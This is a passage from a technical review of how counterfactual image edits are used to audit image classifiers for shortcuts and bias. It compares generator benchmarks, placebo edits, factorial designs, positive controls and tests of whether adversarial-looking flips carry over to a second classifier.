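- Reversibility: editing there and back returns the original, so $f(f(x,a,a'),\,a',a) = x$. This applies only if the unexplained part of an image can be recovered from it exactly.

Each test of a counterfactual generator is easy to pass alone. On coloured digits, a generator that always returned its input scored perfectly on composition and reversibility, but when asked to change the digit it produced the right one only 10.5% of the time. An autoencoder that ignored its input and generated a new digit produced the right one 97% of the time, but its images were three times as far from the originals as those of the same autoencoder used normally. On faces, Monteiro and colleagues could trade preservation of the original image for success at the requested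 edit by choosing how much of the original's code to keep.

They also tested how correlations in the training data affect edits. When digit and colour were independent in training, changing the digit produced a colour error of about 1.3% of the colour scale. When each digit had its own narrow range of colours, the error was 10.7%, and resampling the data to weaken the correlation only reduced it to 6.4%, because some combinations never occurred. When 1% of the digits were given a random colour, resampling reduced the error to 2.3%. By analogy, including a few hundred photographs of bearded blond men in the training data might greatly improve a face generator's edits.

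A generator that fails any of the three axioms is not computing counterfactuals under any causal model. Passing all three does not show that its causal model is correct, since a model in which ageing turns women into men would also satisfy them.

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generator on digits, CelebA faces and brain scans. It kept the measures of composition and effectiveness, dropped reversibility because some edits cannot be undone, and added measures of realism and of how little changed besides the intended edit. A hierarchical autoencoder, which stores an image in codes at several levels of detail, scored better than an ordinary variational autoencoder and a GAN on most measures. After an edit that should have changed nothing, its faces had an LPIPS distance of 0.06 from the originals, compared with about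 0.29 for the other two generators.

The results were much worse with a causal diagram in which age and sex both affect beards and baldness. For beard edits, the best generator had an F1 score of 0.44 and the GAN 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false detections. An audit of the blond classifier needs this kind of edit. The faces were also only 64 pixels wide, and even the hierarchical autoencoder failed at 256 pixels. The scores also depend on separate predictors that detect the attributes in the edited images, and Melistas and colleagues have to assume that these predictors are accurate.

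### Attribute amplification

Hierarchical autoencoders sometimes return almost the same image when given new attributes. To prevent this, developers add counterfactual fine-tuning, a round of training that rewards the generator when a separate predictor detects the intended attributes in the edited image.

In *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) show that fine-tuning a generator with a predictor can alter structures that an edit should leave unchanged. They edited the amount of soft plaque in scans of coronary arteries. Fine-tuning reduced the error in the soft plaque from 17.3 to 14.6 square millimetres, but it roughly doubled the error in the calcified plaque, from 3.5 to 6.8, and in the open channel of the artery, from 5.8 to 12.6. Xia and colleagues think that spurious correlations in the predictor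 carried over to the generator. When they instead guided fine-tuning by measuring each structure from its outline, the errors were 10.3 for soft plaque, 4.0 for calcified plaque and 6.3 for the channel. On chest X-rays, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the errors even in structures that they had not edited.

An edit can also exaggerate an attribute that it should have left alone, for instance by making a woman look more feminine as well as older. This is attribute amplification. According to *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues introduced the term in 2024 for a fault that they had observed in models fine-tuned with predictors. The paper finds another cause in diffusion models, which often use a technique called classifier-free guidance. The model predicts the noise in an image once without the attributes ($\epsilon_\varnothing$) and once with them ($\epsilon_a$),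 then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_a - \epsilon_\varnothing), \qquad w > 1$$

If the attributes are "old" and "female", a large $w$ strengthens both, even though the edit adds only "old". A correct causal diagram doesn't prevent this, because the exaggeration happens after the attributes have been correctly listed. The proposed remedy gives each group of attributes its own weight, so that one can strengthen the edited attributes without strengthening the rest. Amplification is particularly awkward for an audit because the edited woman is still a woman, so checking her attributes won't reveal the problem, but a classifier that responds to femininity will give her a different score.

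### Classifiers that cannot answer

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, ask which classifiers allow counterfactual questions to be answered. They call a type of classifier causally interpretable for a given question if any two models of that type that agree on all the data must also agree on the answer. They prove that classifiers that work from pixels are never causally interpretable.

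In their example, two classifiers label a smiling man "attractive". One responds to the smile, and the other to a hidden factor that is also visible in the image and has coincided with smiling in every photograph so far. The two have always agreed, but if the man had not smiled, only the first would have changed its answer.

If a classifier works from a list of named attributes, the data may be enough to estimate how it would respond to a change in one of them, but only if the list leaves out everything that attribute affects. For example, smiling raises the cheekbones. If a classifier uses only smiling and sex, its output had someone not smiled can be estimated. This isn't possible if it also uses cheekbones, because the data don't show whose cheekbones would have dropped. Leaving out cheekbones may make the classifier less accurate. In a test with coloured digits and bars, the most accurate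 classifier used all three attributes, and estimates of how it would respond to a different digit were badly wrong.

The theorem concerns what an auditor can learn from existing photographs and predictions. It would be a serious obstacle to auditing image classifiers, nearly all of which work from pixels, if auditors had only that data. But an auditor can also run a classifier on new images, and could tell the two classifiers apart by running both on a picture with the hidden factor but no smile. The auditor still would not know whether the man would have looked like that picture had he not smiled, but that uncertainty is about the man, not the classifier.

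### When the direct effect is enough

Auditors often don't need to know how the person would have looked if an attribute had been different. They can test whether the blond classifier responds to beards by adding a beard, holding everything else fixed and running the classifier, without knowing why some men grow beards. The causal arrows between attributes don't matter here because the auditor sets every attribute directly. Monteiro and colleagues use edits of this kind, which change one attribute and hold the others at their old values. Goyal and colleagues likewise didn't need a causal model of how objects get into bathrooms to paste an object into a bathroom image.

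Measuring the total effect of an attribute and measuring its direct effect can require opposite edits. Melistas and colleagues show a picture of a man that a generator has changed into a woman with a beard, as an example of what goes wrong without a causal model. The beard is a mistake when measuring the total effect of sex, but it has to stay when measuring the direct effect, because removing it would confuse the effect of sex with that of facial hair.

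I think this reply succeeds for most audits, but the auditor still needs knowledge about the scene to decide what counts as part of an attribute. Age is visible only through wrinkles, grey hair, glasses and the like, so an edit that holds all of them fixed changes nothing. "The direct effect of age" means little without a list of what was held fixed. Adding a beard also hides the chin, so the auditor has to decide whether a response to the missing chin counts as a response to the beard.

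Some attributes cannot vary separately. For example, an edit cannot make a person's hair entirely black while keeping it entirely blond. Goyal and colleagues point out that their definition may fail for such mutually exclusive attributes. An edit must also preserve unlabelled attributes, and whether it does depends more on the editing tool than on any causal diagram.

Finally, an attribute's direct effect can depend on the values at which the other attributes are held. If a classifier added 2 to its score for grey hair only on wrinkled faces, an auditor who tested only unwrinkled faces would find no effect and wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores grey hair. To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs to know which combinations of attributes will occur when the classifier is used, and how often, but doesn't need to know what causes what.

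## The argument for treating edited images as experimental stimuli

An auditor who adds a beard to a photograph and runs the classifier again is carrying out an experiment. The edit may also change other parts of the image, and medical researchers have a similar problem with treatments. A patient who takes a new pill also sees a doctor and expects to get better, and any of these could help. Researchers can still test a treatment that changes more than one thing. They give other patients a placebo, measure what else changed, and enrol enough people to tell an effect from chance.

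On this view, an edited image is an experimental treatment, and realism is only one of the things to check, because a realistic edit can still change more than the intended attribute. A face that looks slightly artificial can be informative if the auditor compares it with another face that the same tool made artificial in the same way.

*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) formalizes the requirement that such an experiment be able to change the feature of interest without changing the other features that affect the outcome. If a generator darkened the hair by the same amount every time it added a beard, no number of trials could separate the effect of the beard from the effect of the darker hair. If it darkened the hair only sometimes, an auditor who recorded when could still separate them.

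### Edits to a smile detector

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, audited a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA photographs. They trained a GAN on CelebA, then fitted a linear boundary between the codes of images with an attribute, such as heavy makeup, and the codes of images without it. Moving a code $z$ in the direction $d$ perpendicular to this boundary adds the attribute. To keep smiles out of $d$, they used equal shares of smiling people on both sides. They measured the classifier's sensitivity as its average change in score:

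$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

where $G$ is the generator and $f$ the classifier. Edits to several attributes, including age and makeup, changed the classifier's answer on some faces whose mouths looked nearly the same before and after.

Denton and colleagues say a large sensitivity could arise because the classifier responds to the attribute, or because the edit changed something else that the classifier responds to. Their makeup edits often changed the hair as well, and sometimes added or removed a beard. They also warn that the GAN's codes contain no model of causation, so an edit for age that changes hair colour is not evidence that ageing changes hair colour.

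That warning concerns causal relations between attributes. Denton and colleagues still thought their method could causally link an image feature to the classifier's output, but this requires knowing which features the edit changed. To find this out, they proposed asking people what differences they see between the two images. But for this audit they inspected the faces themselves and left a larger test to later work.

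### Human ratings of synthetic faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, ran an experiment with such ratings. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found, using portraits of politicians from African and Scandinavian parliaments, that three commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers and found the same pattern on a replica of the portrait dataset. But few of its light-skinned women had short hair, so hair length might explain part of the difference in error rates.

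They used StyleGAN2 to make 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each face on each of seven attributes and on how fake it looked. Together with earlier ratings of 5,000 faces, used to find the directions for the edits, this came to 520,000 ratings, which took about ten hours and cost roughly $6,200 at 1.2 cents each.

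The ratings, not the generator's settings, determined what each face counted as. If the generator was set to "female" but people saw a man, the face counted as a man. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, as well as children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000. They then fitted a logistic regression for the probability $p$ that a classifier gets a face wrong:

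$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Each $x_j$ is 1 if people saw a certain attribute in the face and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates the effect of that attribute with the other rated attributes held fixed. The regression can therefore correct for a side effect of an edit, as long as people rated that side effect and it doesn't always accompany the edit.

Gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all had significant effects on errors, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. The politicians' portraits suggest reducing errors by adding dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the experiment suggests adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin colours.

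The result for skin colour is less secure than it might seem from the number of ratings. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed afterwards that changing dark-skinned men into women tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. The earrings could have helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women and so hidden a real effect of skin colour. Longer hair on men often came with a beard. People had rated beards, but Balakrishnan and colleagues still suspect the beards are why longer hair did not lead to more errors on men.

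*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends this approach to systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Other researchers have people screen edits rather than measure them. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators check whether each edit changed a person's apparent sex correctly and preserved everything else. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automates part of this check by outlining the region an edit should affect and requiring enough change inside it and little outside. This automated check would catch an earring added during an edit to the chin, but not a change to the jaw under a new beard.

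### Placebo edits

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, combines automatic checks with a statistical test in a procedure called PEEL. Its purpose is to retrain classifiers so that they stop relying on shortcuts, but it has to find the shortcuts first. In the version that needs no list of suspects, it works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, describes pictures that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong and others that it gets right with high confidence. Language models turn the differences into hypotheses, such as that a seaside setting matters.
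2. An editor adds the suspected attribute to some pictures and removes it from others.
3. A validator, another use of the vision-language model, rejects edits that altered the main object or did not make the requested change.
4. A significance test compares the effect of the remaining edits with the effect of edits that should be irrelevant. The effect is the change in the classifier's margin, which is how far its score for one label exceeds its score for the other.
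5. An audit examines up to 50 accepted edits and discards the attribute if too many of them changed what the label describes.

PEEL then retrains the classifier on edited pictures and repeats the search.

The outcome of the test depends heavily on the choice of irrelevant edits. Alavi first used slight blurring and small changes in brightness. But the procedure selects pictures with unusually high or low margins, and almost any large edit moves those margins back towards the middle. A large edit to an attribute can therefore shift the margin more than a slight blur does, even if the attribute has no effect.

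A placebo edit of the same kind is a fairer comparison. If the real edit replaces a forest with a lake, the placebo replaces the forest with another forest, and if the real edit removes a watermark, the placebo moves it elsewhere in the picture. Alavi ran 30 placebos through the original test as if they were real edits, and the test wrongly confirmed 10 of them. In a larger check, it wrongly confirmed 14 of 64. With a placebo as the comparison, the test confirmed none of the 64 and still confirmed all 34 real edits from the first round.

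Alavi added this rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data, but the differences were large. In a set of bird photographs, removing the suspected background lowered the margin by about 9 on average, compared with about 2 for the placebo.

A placebo edit controls only for the changes it shares with the real edit. Redrawing a man's bare chin is a reasonable placebo for adding a beard, because both edits leave the editor's usual traces on the skin. But if the editor also darkens the hair when it adds a beard, and not when it redraws the chin, the placebo will not control for that change. The measured effect of the beard will then include any effect of the darker hair, and using more pictures will not remove it.

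### Exact and generated edits

Some of Alavi's test pictures consist of separate layers, so one can replace the background without touching a single pixel of the bird or car. These exact edits show what the procedure can achieve when editing is not the problem. The table gives accuracy on the worst-classified group after retraining:

| Pictures | Ordinary training | With exact edits | With generated edits |
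|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background and watermark as shortcuts | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Birds, background as shortcut | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| Cars, background and nearby object as shortcuts | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 44.8% | not possible | 42.8% |

The comparison somewhat favours the exact edits, because a language model only had to match each hypothesis to one of a few ready-made operations, all relevant. Generated edits also helped on two sets of dog pictures for which no exact edits exist, raising the figure from 55.1% to 73.2% on one and from 34.1% to 46.5% on the other.

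The generated edits often failed to make the intended change. On the birds and cars, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other, although some were never meant to. The equivalent in a medical trial would be patients who don't take their pills. If changing the background would lower the margin by 8, but only a quarter of the edits change it, the measured average drop is 2. An attribute can therefore appear unimportant just because the editor is bad at changing it.

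Edits can also have the opposite problem of changing too much. Alavi calls an edit a false accept if it passes the validator even though it altered what the label describes. When the image editor InstructPix2Pix could redraw the whole picture, it altered the bird or car in at least 75% of its edits. Depending on the dataset, 38.5% to 81.4% of the edits that the validator accepted had this damage. Protecting the object's pixels reduced this to nearly zero. Protection works for changing the lake behind a bird, but not for making a woman look like a man, because that edit has to change her face.

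On CelebA, PEEL tested the hypothesis that a blond-hair classifier responds to whether a picture shows a man. The gender edits changed the classifier's margin significantly more than irrelevant edits did ($p = 0.003$). But the audit found that 11 of 33 accepted edits had changed the hair colour or turned the person into someone else, so PEEL discarded the hypothesis. The classifier's errors on real blond men suggest that it may well respond to gender, but these edits could not establish that.

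A hypothesis about beards passed both the test and the audit in the same run. Retraining with beard edits lowered accuracy on the worst group, blond men, from 44.8% to 35.0%. Alavi suspects the beard edits disturbed the part of the face that also shows the hair, but did not test this. In two other runs, the audit rejected every hypothesis that had passed the test, so the classifier did not change.

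### How false accepts affect a result

An audit can also show how much of a measured effect might come from bad edits. Let $r$ be the share of accepted edits that change the classifier's answer, and $\delta$ the share that are false accepts. If $v$ is the rate of changed answers among valid edits and $b$ the rate among false accepts, then

$$r = (1-\delta)\,v + \delta\,b$$

Nobody knows $b$, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in these extremes gives

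$$\frac{r-\delta}{1-\delta} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-\delta}$$

Alavi uses the upper bound to limit how often a retrained classifier could still fail. The lower bound follows from the same equation and is more useful for showing that an attribute has an effect.

Suppose that 12% of accepted edits change the classifier's answer and 10% are false accepts. Out of 1,000 accepted edits, 120 change the answer and 100 are invalid, which leaves 900 valid edits. If none of the invalid edits changed the answer, the rate among valid edits is 120/900, or 13.3%. If all 100 did, only 20 of the changes came from valid edits, and the rate is 20/900, or 2.2%. If the classifier detects blond hair and the invalid edits darken the hair, the true rate is probably nearer to 2.2%.

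These figures ignore sampling error. If an audit of 50 edits finds no bad ones, the true share of bad edits could be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. A 4% rate of changed answers could then come entirely from bad edits that the audit missed. Ruling out a share of 2% would take about 150 audited edits with no bad ones.

Counting changed answers can also miss an effect. Alavi trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs with eight added shortcuts, each of which predicted the label 95% of the time. Changing any one shortcut altered at most 1.3% of the network's answers, because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the test based on margins found all eight in every run. The usual definition of a counterfactual image requires the edit to flip the label, so an auditor who considers only such images could make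 the same mistake.

### Factorial designs

Testing attributes one at a time takes many images. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead varied three together and made all eight combinations, which statisticians call a full factorial design. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes using only a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. Three attributes, for example, can share four images:

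| Image | Beard | Glasses | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |

The estimated effect of a beard is the average score of images 2 and 4 minus the average score of images 1 and 3. Each pair includes one face with glasses and one with a hat, so those effects cancel. But if a beard and glasses have an extra effect together, it will look like an effect of the hat, because the hat appears only when both or neither are present.

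Using more images can keep an attribute's effect from being confused with the joint effects of others. Sarkar's example uses 8 images instead of all 32 combinations of five attributes. That is too few to separate these effects for every attribute, but 16 would be enough. Two of Sarkar's three experiments used 5,000 and 400 images in their analysis, so they provide little evidence of how well such small designs work.

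Sarkar analyses the results with analysis of variance. For each attribute, one groups the images by its value and calculates

$$F = \frac{\text{variation between the groups}}{\text{variation within the groups}}$$

where the variation is in the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong it is. An attribute with no effect gives an $F$ of around 1. In one test, Sarkar trained a network on pictures in which a shape's horizontal position always matched its label. Horizontal position had an $F$ of 2.1, which was significant, and this fell to 1.0 after retraining on data chosen to correct the problem.

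Sarkar also compared two programs that draw coloured shapes. One varied every attribute separately, while the other made "rough" shapes 30% larger and "sketchy" ones 21% smaller. With the faulty program, the $F$ for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the $F$ for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Part of the effect of size was attributed to style, as expected when style also changes size.

The fault could be detected only because a perfect program was available for comparison. Someone with only the faulty program would see a value of 7.1 and conclude that the classifier relies on style. The $F$ for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, although the fault did not involve shape, so a shift in these values does not reliably identify which attribute leaked into which. Measuring the size of each drawn shape would reveal the problem more directly, much as the human ratings did for faces.

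### Positive controls

Placebos show whether a test raises false alarms. To check whether it can detect a real dependence, researchers can use a positive control, which is a classifier built to depend on a known attribute. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this for skin cancer in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. Their diffusion model can edit seven features that doctors use to assess moles. Edits to four of them mainly changed the intended feature but also changed others.

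The audit failed the criterion that Rahman and colleagues had set in advance, partly because the positive controls were built in a way that mixed the target feature with others. With 16 better-matched controls, the audit identified the correct feature for all of them, while concept activation vectors, the technique behind TCAV, did so for 11. The audit also succeeded on all 12 controls that used labels from a second source, though these covered only three features.

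This is encouraging because researchers can still identify the right feature from an imperfect edit that changes several, if the edit's main effect is large enough. But the successful controls came after the planned test failed, and an exploratory analysis suggested that side effects of the edits partly hid the classifiers' responses to blood vessels.

### Unreliable validators and missing suspects

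A validator is usually another neural network, so Kelly and colleagues' objection to explaining one black box with another applies to it too. Alavi's audits were all automatic and used either the known layers of a picture or a second model. CelebA had no layers to check against, so the figure of 11 in 33 depends on the outputs of other networks.

A validator may also share the classifier's weaknesses. Alavi tested a rival method in which a network learns to make edits that change the classifier's answer. Any edit is allowed if CLIP, a model that matches images with text, still recognises the object. CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of the edits that had altered the object. On the cat and dog pictures, many accepted edits had replaced most of the image with stripes and green texture. CLIP was also worse at recognising birds against unusual backgrounds, so it can make the same mistakes as the classifier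 it is helping to audit.

This objection is serious, but people can check a sample of the validator's decisions. At the price Balakrishnan and colleagues paid, having five people rate 50 edits on eight questions would cost $24. People may still miss subtle changes, and no list of questions covers everything an edit might alter.

A harder objection to answer is that these experiments test only the attributes someone proposes. Sarkar's method covers only attributes the image generator lets users set. In Alavi's runs with generated edits, PEEL never retained a hypothesis about the watermark, although the classifier relied on it. Letting a network search freely for edits did not help. With a perfect validator in place of CLIP, the rival method found almost nothing, and it never tried replacing the whole background.

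Methods that search through a generator, such as StylEx, can find candidate attributes that nobody had thought of, and an experiment can then test them with placebos and audits. But even if the tests find no dependence on any of the listed attributes, the classifier may still depend on something that neither the auditor nor the search identified.

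## Can a realistic edit still be an adversarial example?

Searching through a generator makes meaningless changes to an image smaller, but they can still alter the classifier's output if its gradient is steep enough. The manifold of realistic images may also contain some that the classifier gets wrong for no apparent reason.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for such images in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. In their definition, an edited image $\tilde{x}$ on the manifold is adversarial if

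$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other label } y'$$

where $y$ is the true label of the original and $p$ gives the probability of each label among real images. The edited image must still belong to its old class, judged by the data, while the classifier puts it in another.

Stutz and colleagues wrote a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifts, rotates, slants and resizes them, so they knew the manifold of its images exactly. Ordinary attacks on the pixels moved images off this manifold almost at a right angle. The closest image to an attacked one that the program could draw was nearly always the original letter. They then attacked the program's settings instead, keeping the letter the same, and found properly drawn letters that the classifier misclassified. For handwritten characters and clothing,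 they trained a separate generator for each class, so that an edited 8 would remain an 8. One of these edits removed the tail of an 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

Classifiers trained on more images made fewer errors on test images and were fooled less often by the on-manifold attacks, but the pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes. This is fairly reassuring for an auditor, who wants to find ordinary mistakes on realistic images, such as a bearded blond man labelled "not blond". It is less reassuring for photographs, because the generators modelled the faces in CelebA poorly and most of the attacked images did not look realistic.

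Both generators and the attacks that use them have improved since then. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that search a diffusion model's codes for images that fool a classifier. These images often fool other classifiers too.

Counterfactual methods may exploit the same weaknesses as adversarial attacks, even when they aren't designed to. Sevellec and colleagues ran their flow model on a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. Only 83.5% of the edits reached the target label, compared with 100% for the ordinary classifier, but the edited images were closer to real ones (55.7 on their distance measure, down from 62.5). They attribute the lower success rate to the loss of small, brittle responses that their method could otherwise exploit. If they are right, some of the edits for the ordinary classifier relied on those responses.

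### Flips that carry over to a second classifier

A classifier's score for "smiling" may fall steadily as a mouth closes, but it may also dip at some slight change in skin texture. A search for the nearest realistic image with another label can end in that dip, and the resulting image is weak evidence of how the classifier treats smiles in general. Bender and colleagues measured how often this happens in tests of their smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE).

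To detect such cases, they train a second network to imitate the first one's outputs, starting from different random weights, and run it on the edited images. The non-adversarial rate is

$$\frac{\text{edits that flip both networks}}{\text{edits that flip the original}}$$

The idea is that a dip peculiar to one set of weights should be missing from the copy.

Three of their datasets contain a shortcut that they know about:

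- The square dataset consists of synthetic pictures of a small square on a plain background. The label depends on whether the square is bright, but bright squares mostly come with bright backgrounds. The background covers more pixels and never moves, so the classifier learns to use it instead.
- In a modified version of CelebA, a mark like a copyright tag appears in the bottom right corner of the photograph, and its presence is correlated with smiling.
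- In a set of tissue images called Camelyon17, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so a classifier can identify the hospital instead of the tumour.

They compared SCE with DiME, ACE and FastDiME, a faster variant of DiME. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of attempts that flipped the original classifier, and the second is the share of those flips that carried over to the copy:

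| Classifier | DiME | ACE | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 100% / 91% | 99% / 98% | 100% / 78% | 81% / 93% |
| Blond hair | 92% / 64% | 51% / 80% | 75% / 52% | 91% / 98% |
| Smiling, with tag | 88.5% / 12.4% | 34% / 56% | 57.5% / 14.8% | 94% / 100% |
| Square | 32% / 28% | 3% / 100% | 24% / 37% | 100% / 96% |
| Tumour, with hospital shortcut | 93% / 45% | 57% / 29% | 78% / 60% | 53% / 100% |

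All four methods use a diffusion model to keep their edits realistic. Even so, out of 1,000 attempts on the tagged faces, DiME would flip the original classifier 885 times but would flip both networks only about 110 times. On the untagged faces, 91% of its flips carried over to the second network. A method's good result on one classifier is therefore weak evidence that its flips can be trusted on another.

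### Smoothing the classifier's gradient

SCE tries to avoid the dips by following the gradient of a smoother classifier. Bender and colleagues train this surrogate to imitate the original on adversarial examples and on blends of two photographs. They also discourage it from being overconfident, and build it from functions without sharp corners. SCE then repeats these steps:

1. It filters the image through the diffusion model as ACE does, but follows the surrogate's gradient instead of the original classifier's.
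2. It restores the areas that have hardly changed. ACE does this only once, at the end.
3. It runs the original classifier on the result, and stops if the score has passed a set threshold.

The surrogate therefore chooses the direction of the edit, and the original classifier decides when it is finished.

SCE finds a second counterfactual for the same image by blocking the changes it made the first time. In the paper's illustration, the first edit removes a person's bow tie. The second must keep the bow tie, so it removes the hat instead. Without this step, an auditor of the blond classifier might see the darker hair but miss the beard.

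Bender and colleagues removed each component in turn and repeated the test on the squares. The last column gives the share of the classifier's errors that retraining on the edits removed:

| Version of SCE | Flipped | Carried over | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| Without smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
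| Without restoring unchanged areas or penalising change | 100% | 93.6% | 68.7% |
| Without blocking earlier changes | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.9% |

The manifold constraint helps, since fewer than half of SCE's flips carried over without it. But it is not enough, because DiME and FastDiME had the constraint and their flips carried over even less often.

Without smoothing, SCE flipped almost no images, so the 50% in that row is based on very few. Bender and colleagues think searches get stuck where the classifier's score is flat. But DiME flipped 32% of the squares with the ordinary gradient, so SCE's restrictions on what it may change probably make the search harder.

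*SCE-LITE-HQ* tests smoothing with a large ready-made generator instead of one trained on the dataset. On a blond-hair classifier, 44.4% of the flips carried over with the ordinary gradient and 86.7% with the surrogate's. With SmoothGrad, which averages the original classifier's gradient over several noisy copies of the image, 80.0% carried over. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be available without training a surrogate.

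### Retraining on the edits

For the retraining test, a simulated user who knows the correct answers looks at each edit. If the edit changed only the shortcut, the user gives the picture its original label and adds it to the training data. After retraining, one measures accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and calculates

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}$$

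An improvement from 80% to 90% accuracy is a gain of 50%, because it removes half of the errors.

On the tagged faces, the gain was 69.6% for SCE, 37.8% for ACE, 8.3% for FastDiME and 3.0% for DiME. The four methods rank in the same order by non-adversarial rate, which suggests that the flips that carry over are the useful ones.

Later results make this much less clear. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) repeated the square experiment with four random seeds. Again only about a third of DiME's flips carried over, but retraining on its edits removed 69.1% of the errors, compared with 9.3% in the first study. The studies differ in their details, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. On a blond-hair classifier with a planted link to sex, 95.4% of the flips from an older diffusion autoencoder method carried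 over, but retraining removed only 5.0% of the errors on average. For the paper's new method, the figures were 82.7% and 35.5%.

The two papers share a first author, and in each the authors test their own method on measures they chose. SCE ranks first on most measures in the earlier paper, and the new method in the later paper has the largest gain on two of the three datasets. Nobody without a stake in the outcome has yet repeated the comparison, though that is no reason to disbelieve the measurements.

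### What a second classifier can establish

A flip may fail to carry over only because the search stopped early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing a person's mouth lowers the original classifier's "smiling" score from 2.0 to −0.1 and the copy's from 2.3 to 0.2. Both scores fall by 2.1, so the networks respond equally strongly to the mouth, but the edit counts as adversarial because only the original changes its answer. Comparing the changes in score would avoid this mistake.

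Even a flip that depends on one network's weights can matter, because a hospital uses the original classifier, not the copy. If a slight, realistic change in staining switches that classifier's output from "tumour" to "no tumour", a patient could be harmed. Kelly and colleagues would count this flip as a finding, though by itself it supports only the pair claim.

A flip that carries over to another classifier need not be meaningful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues explain why in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They added faint adversarial patterns to the photographs in CIFAR-10 so that a classifier would assign every image of one class to another, such as all the dogs to "cat". They then gave each image the label the classifier now returned, so every label looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on these images and labels correctly classified 43.7%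 of unaltered test photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

The network could only have learned this from the faint patterns, so such patterns must also occur in real photographs and help predict their labels. Two networks trained on the same photographs are likely to learn the same patterns, and an edit that exploits them will change both networks' predictions. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making an explanation look natural can hide features the classifier uses, which is awkward for anyone who requires readable explanations.

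The non-adversarial rate therefore separates the quirks of one network from patterns that several networks learn, but it doesn't measure whether people can recognise those patterns. Bender and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 study. SCE often flipped the blond classifier by painting masks and textures that do not look like part of a photograph of a face, and these flips carried over 96.5% of the time. The earlier paper had presented a similar edit as a success, in which SCE got a face classified as "not smiling" by outlining the face in black and leaving the smile unchanged.

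The 2026 study relies mainly on gain instead, on the grounds that a classifier learns nothing from a meaningless edit. An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues casts doubt on that, since their network learned a good deal from edits that people would call meaningless. Retraining on such edits with the original labels is also a form of adversarial training, which changes what a classifier responds to. A positive gain means that the edits were useful, but people still have to look at them to find out what they show.

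### Choosing a stricter judge

Part of SCE's advantage may come from the similarity between its surrogate and the network used to evaluate it, since both imitate the original classifier. The two are even more alike in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, where the evaluating network is also a smoothed classifier, trained in much the same way as the surrogate. Smoothing can also make a purely adversarial edit more likely to transfer to other networks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that attacks made on a slightly robust network fool other networks far more often than attacks made on an ordinary one, and SCE's surrogate also learns from adversarial examples.

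Before SCE, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) had proposed a second judge in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* and warned that an attack on the first network might also work on the second. On photographs of faces, their judge agreed with 89.9% of the flips from a generative method, but also with 82.8% of those from a plain gradient search that made small, unrealistic changes. The methods were used to explain different classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but a score above 80% evidently does not guarantee a meaningful edit.

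The choice of judge can also change the score considerably. Hvilshøj and colleagues trained one judge on pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and another on values from 0 to 1. On the same edited digits, rescaled to match each judge, the first agreed with 73% of the flips from the gradient search and the second with 48%.

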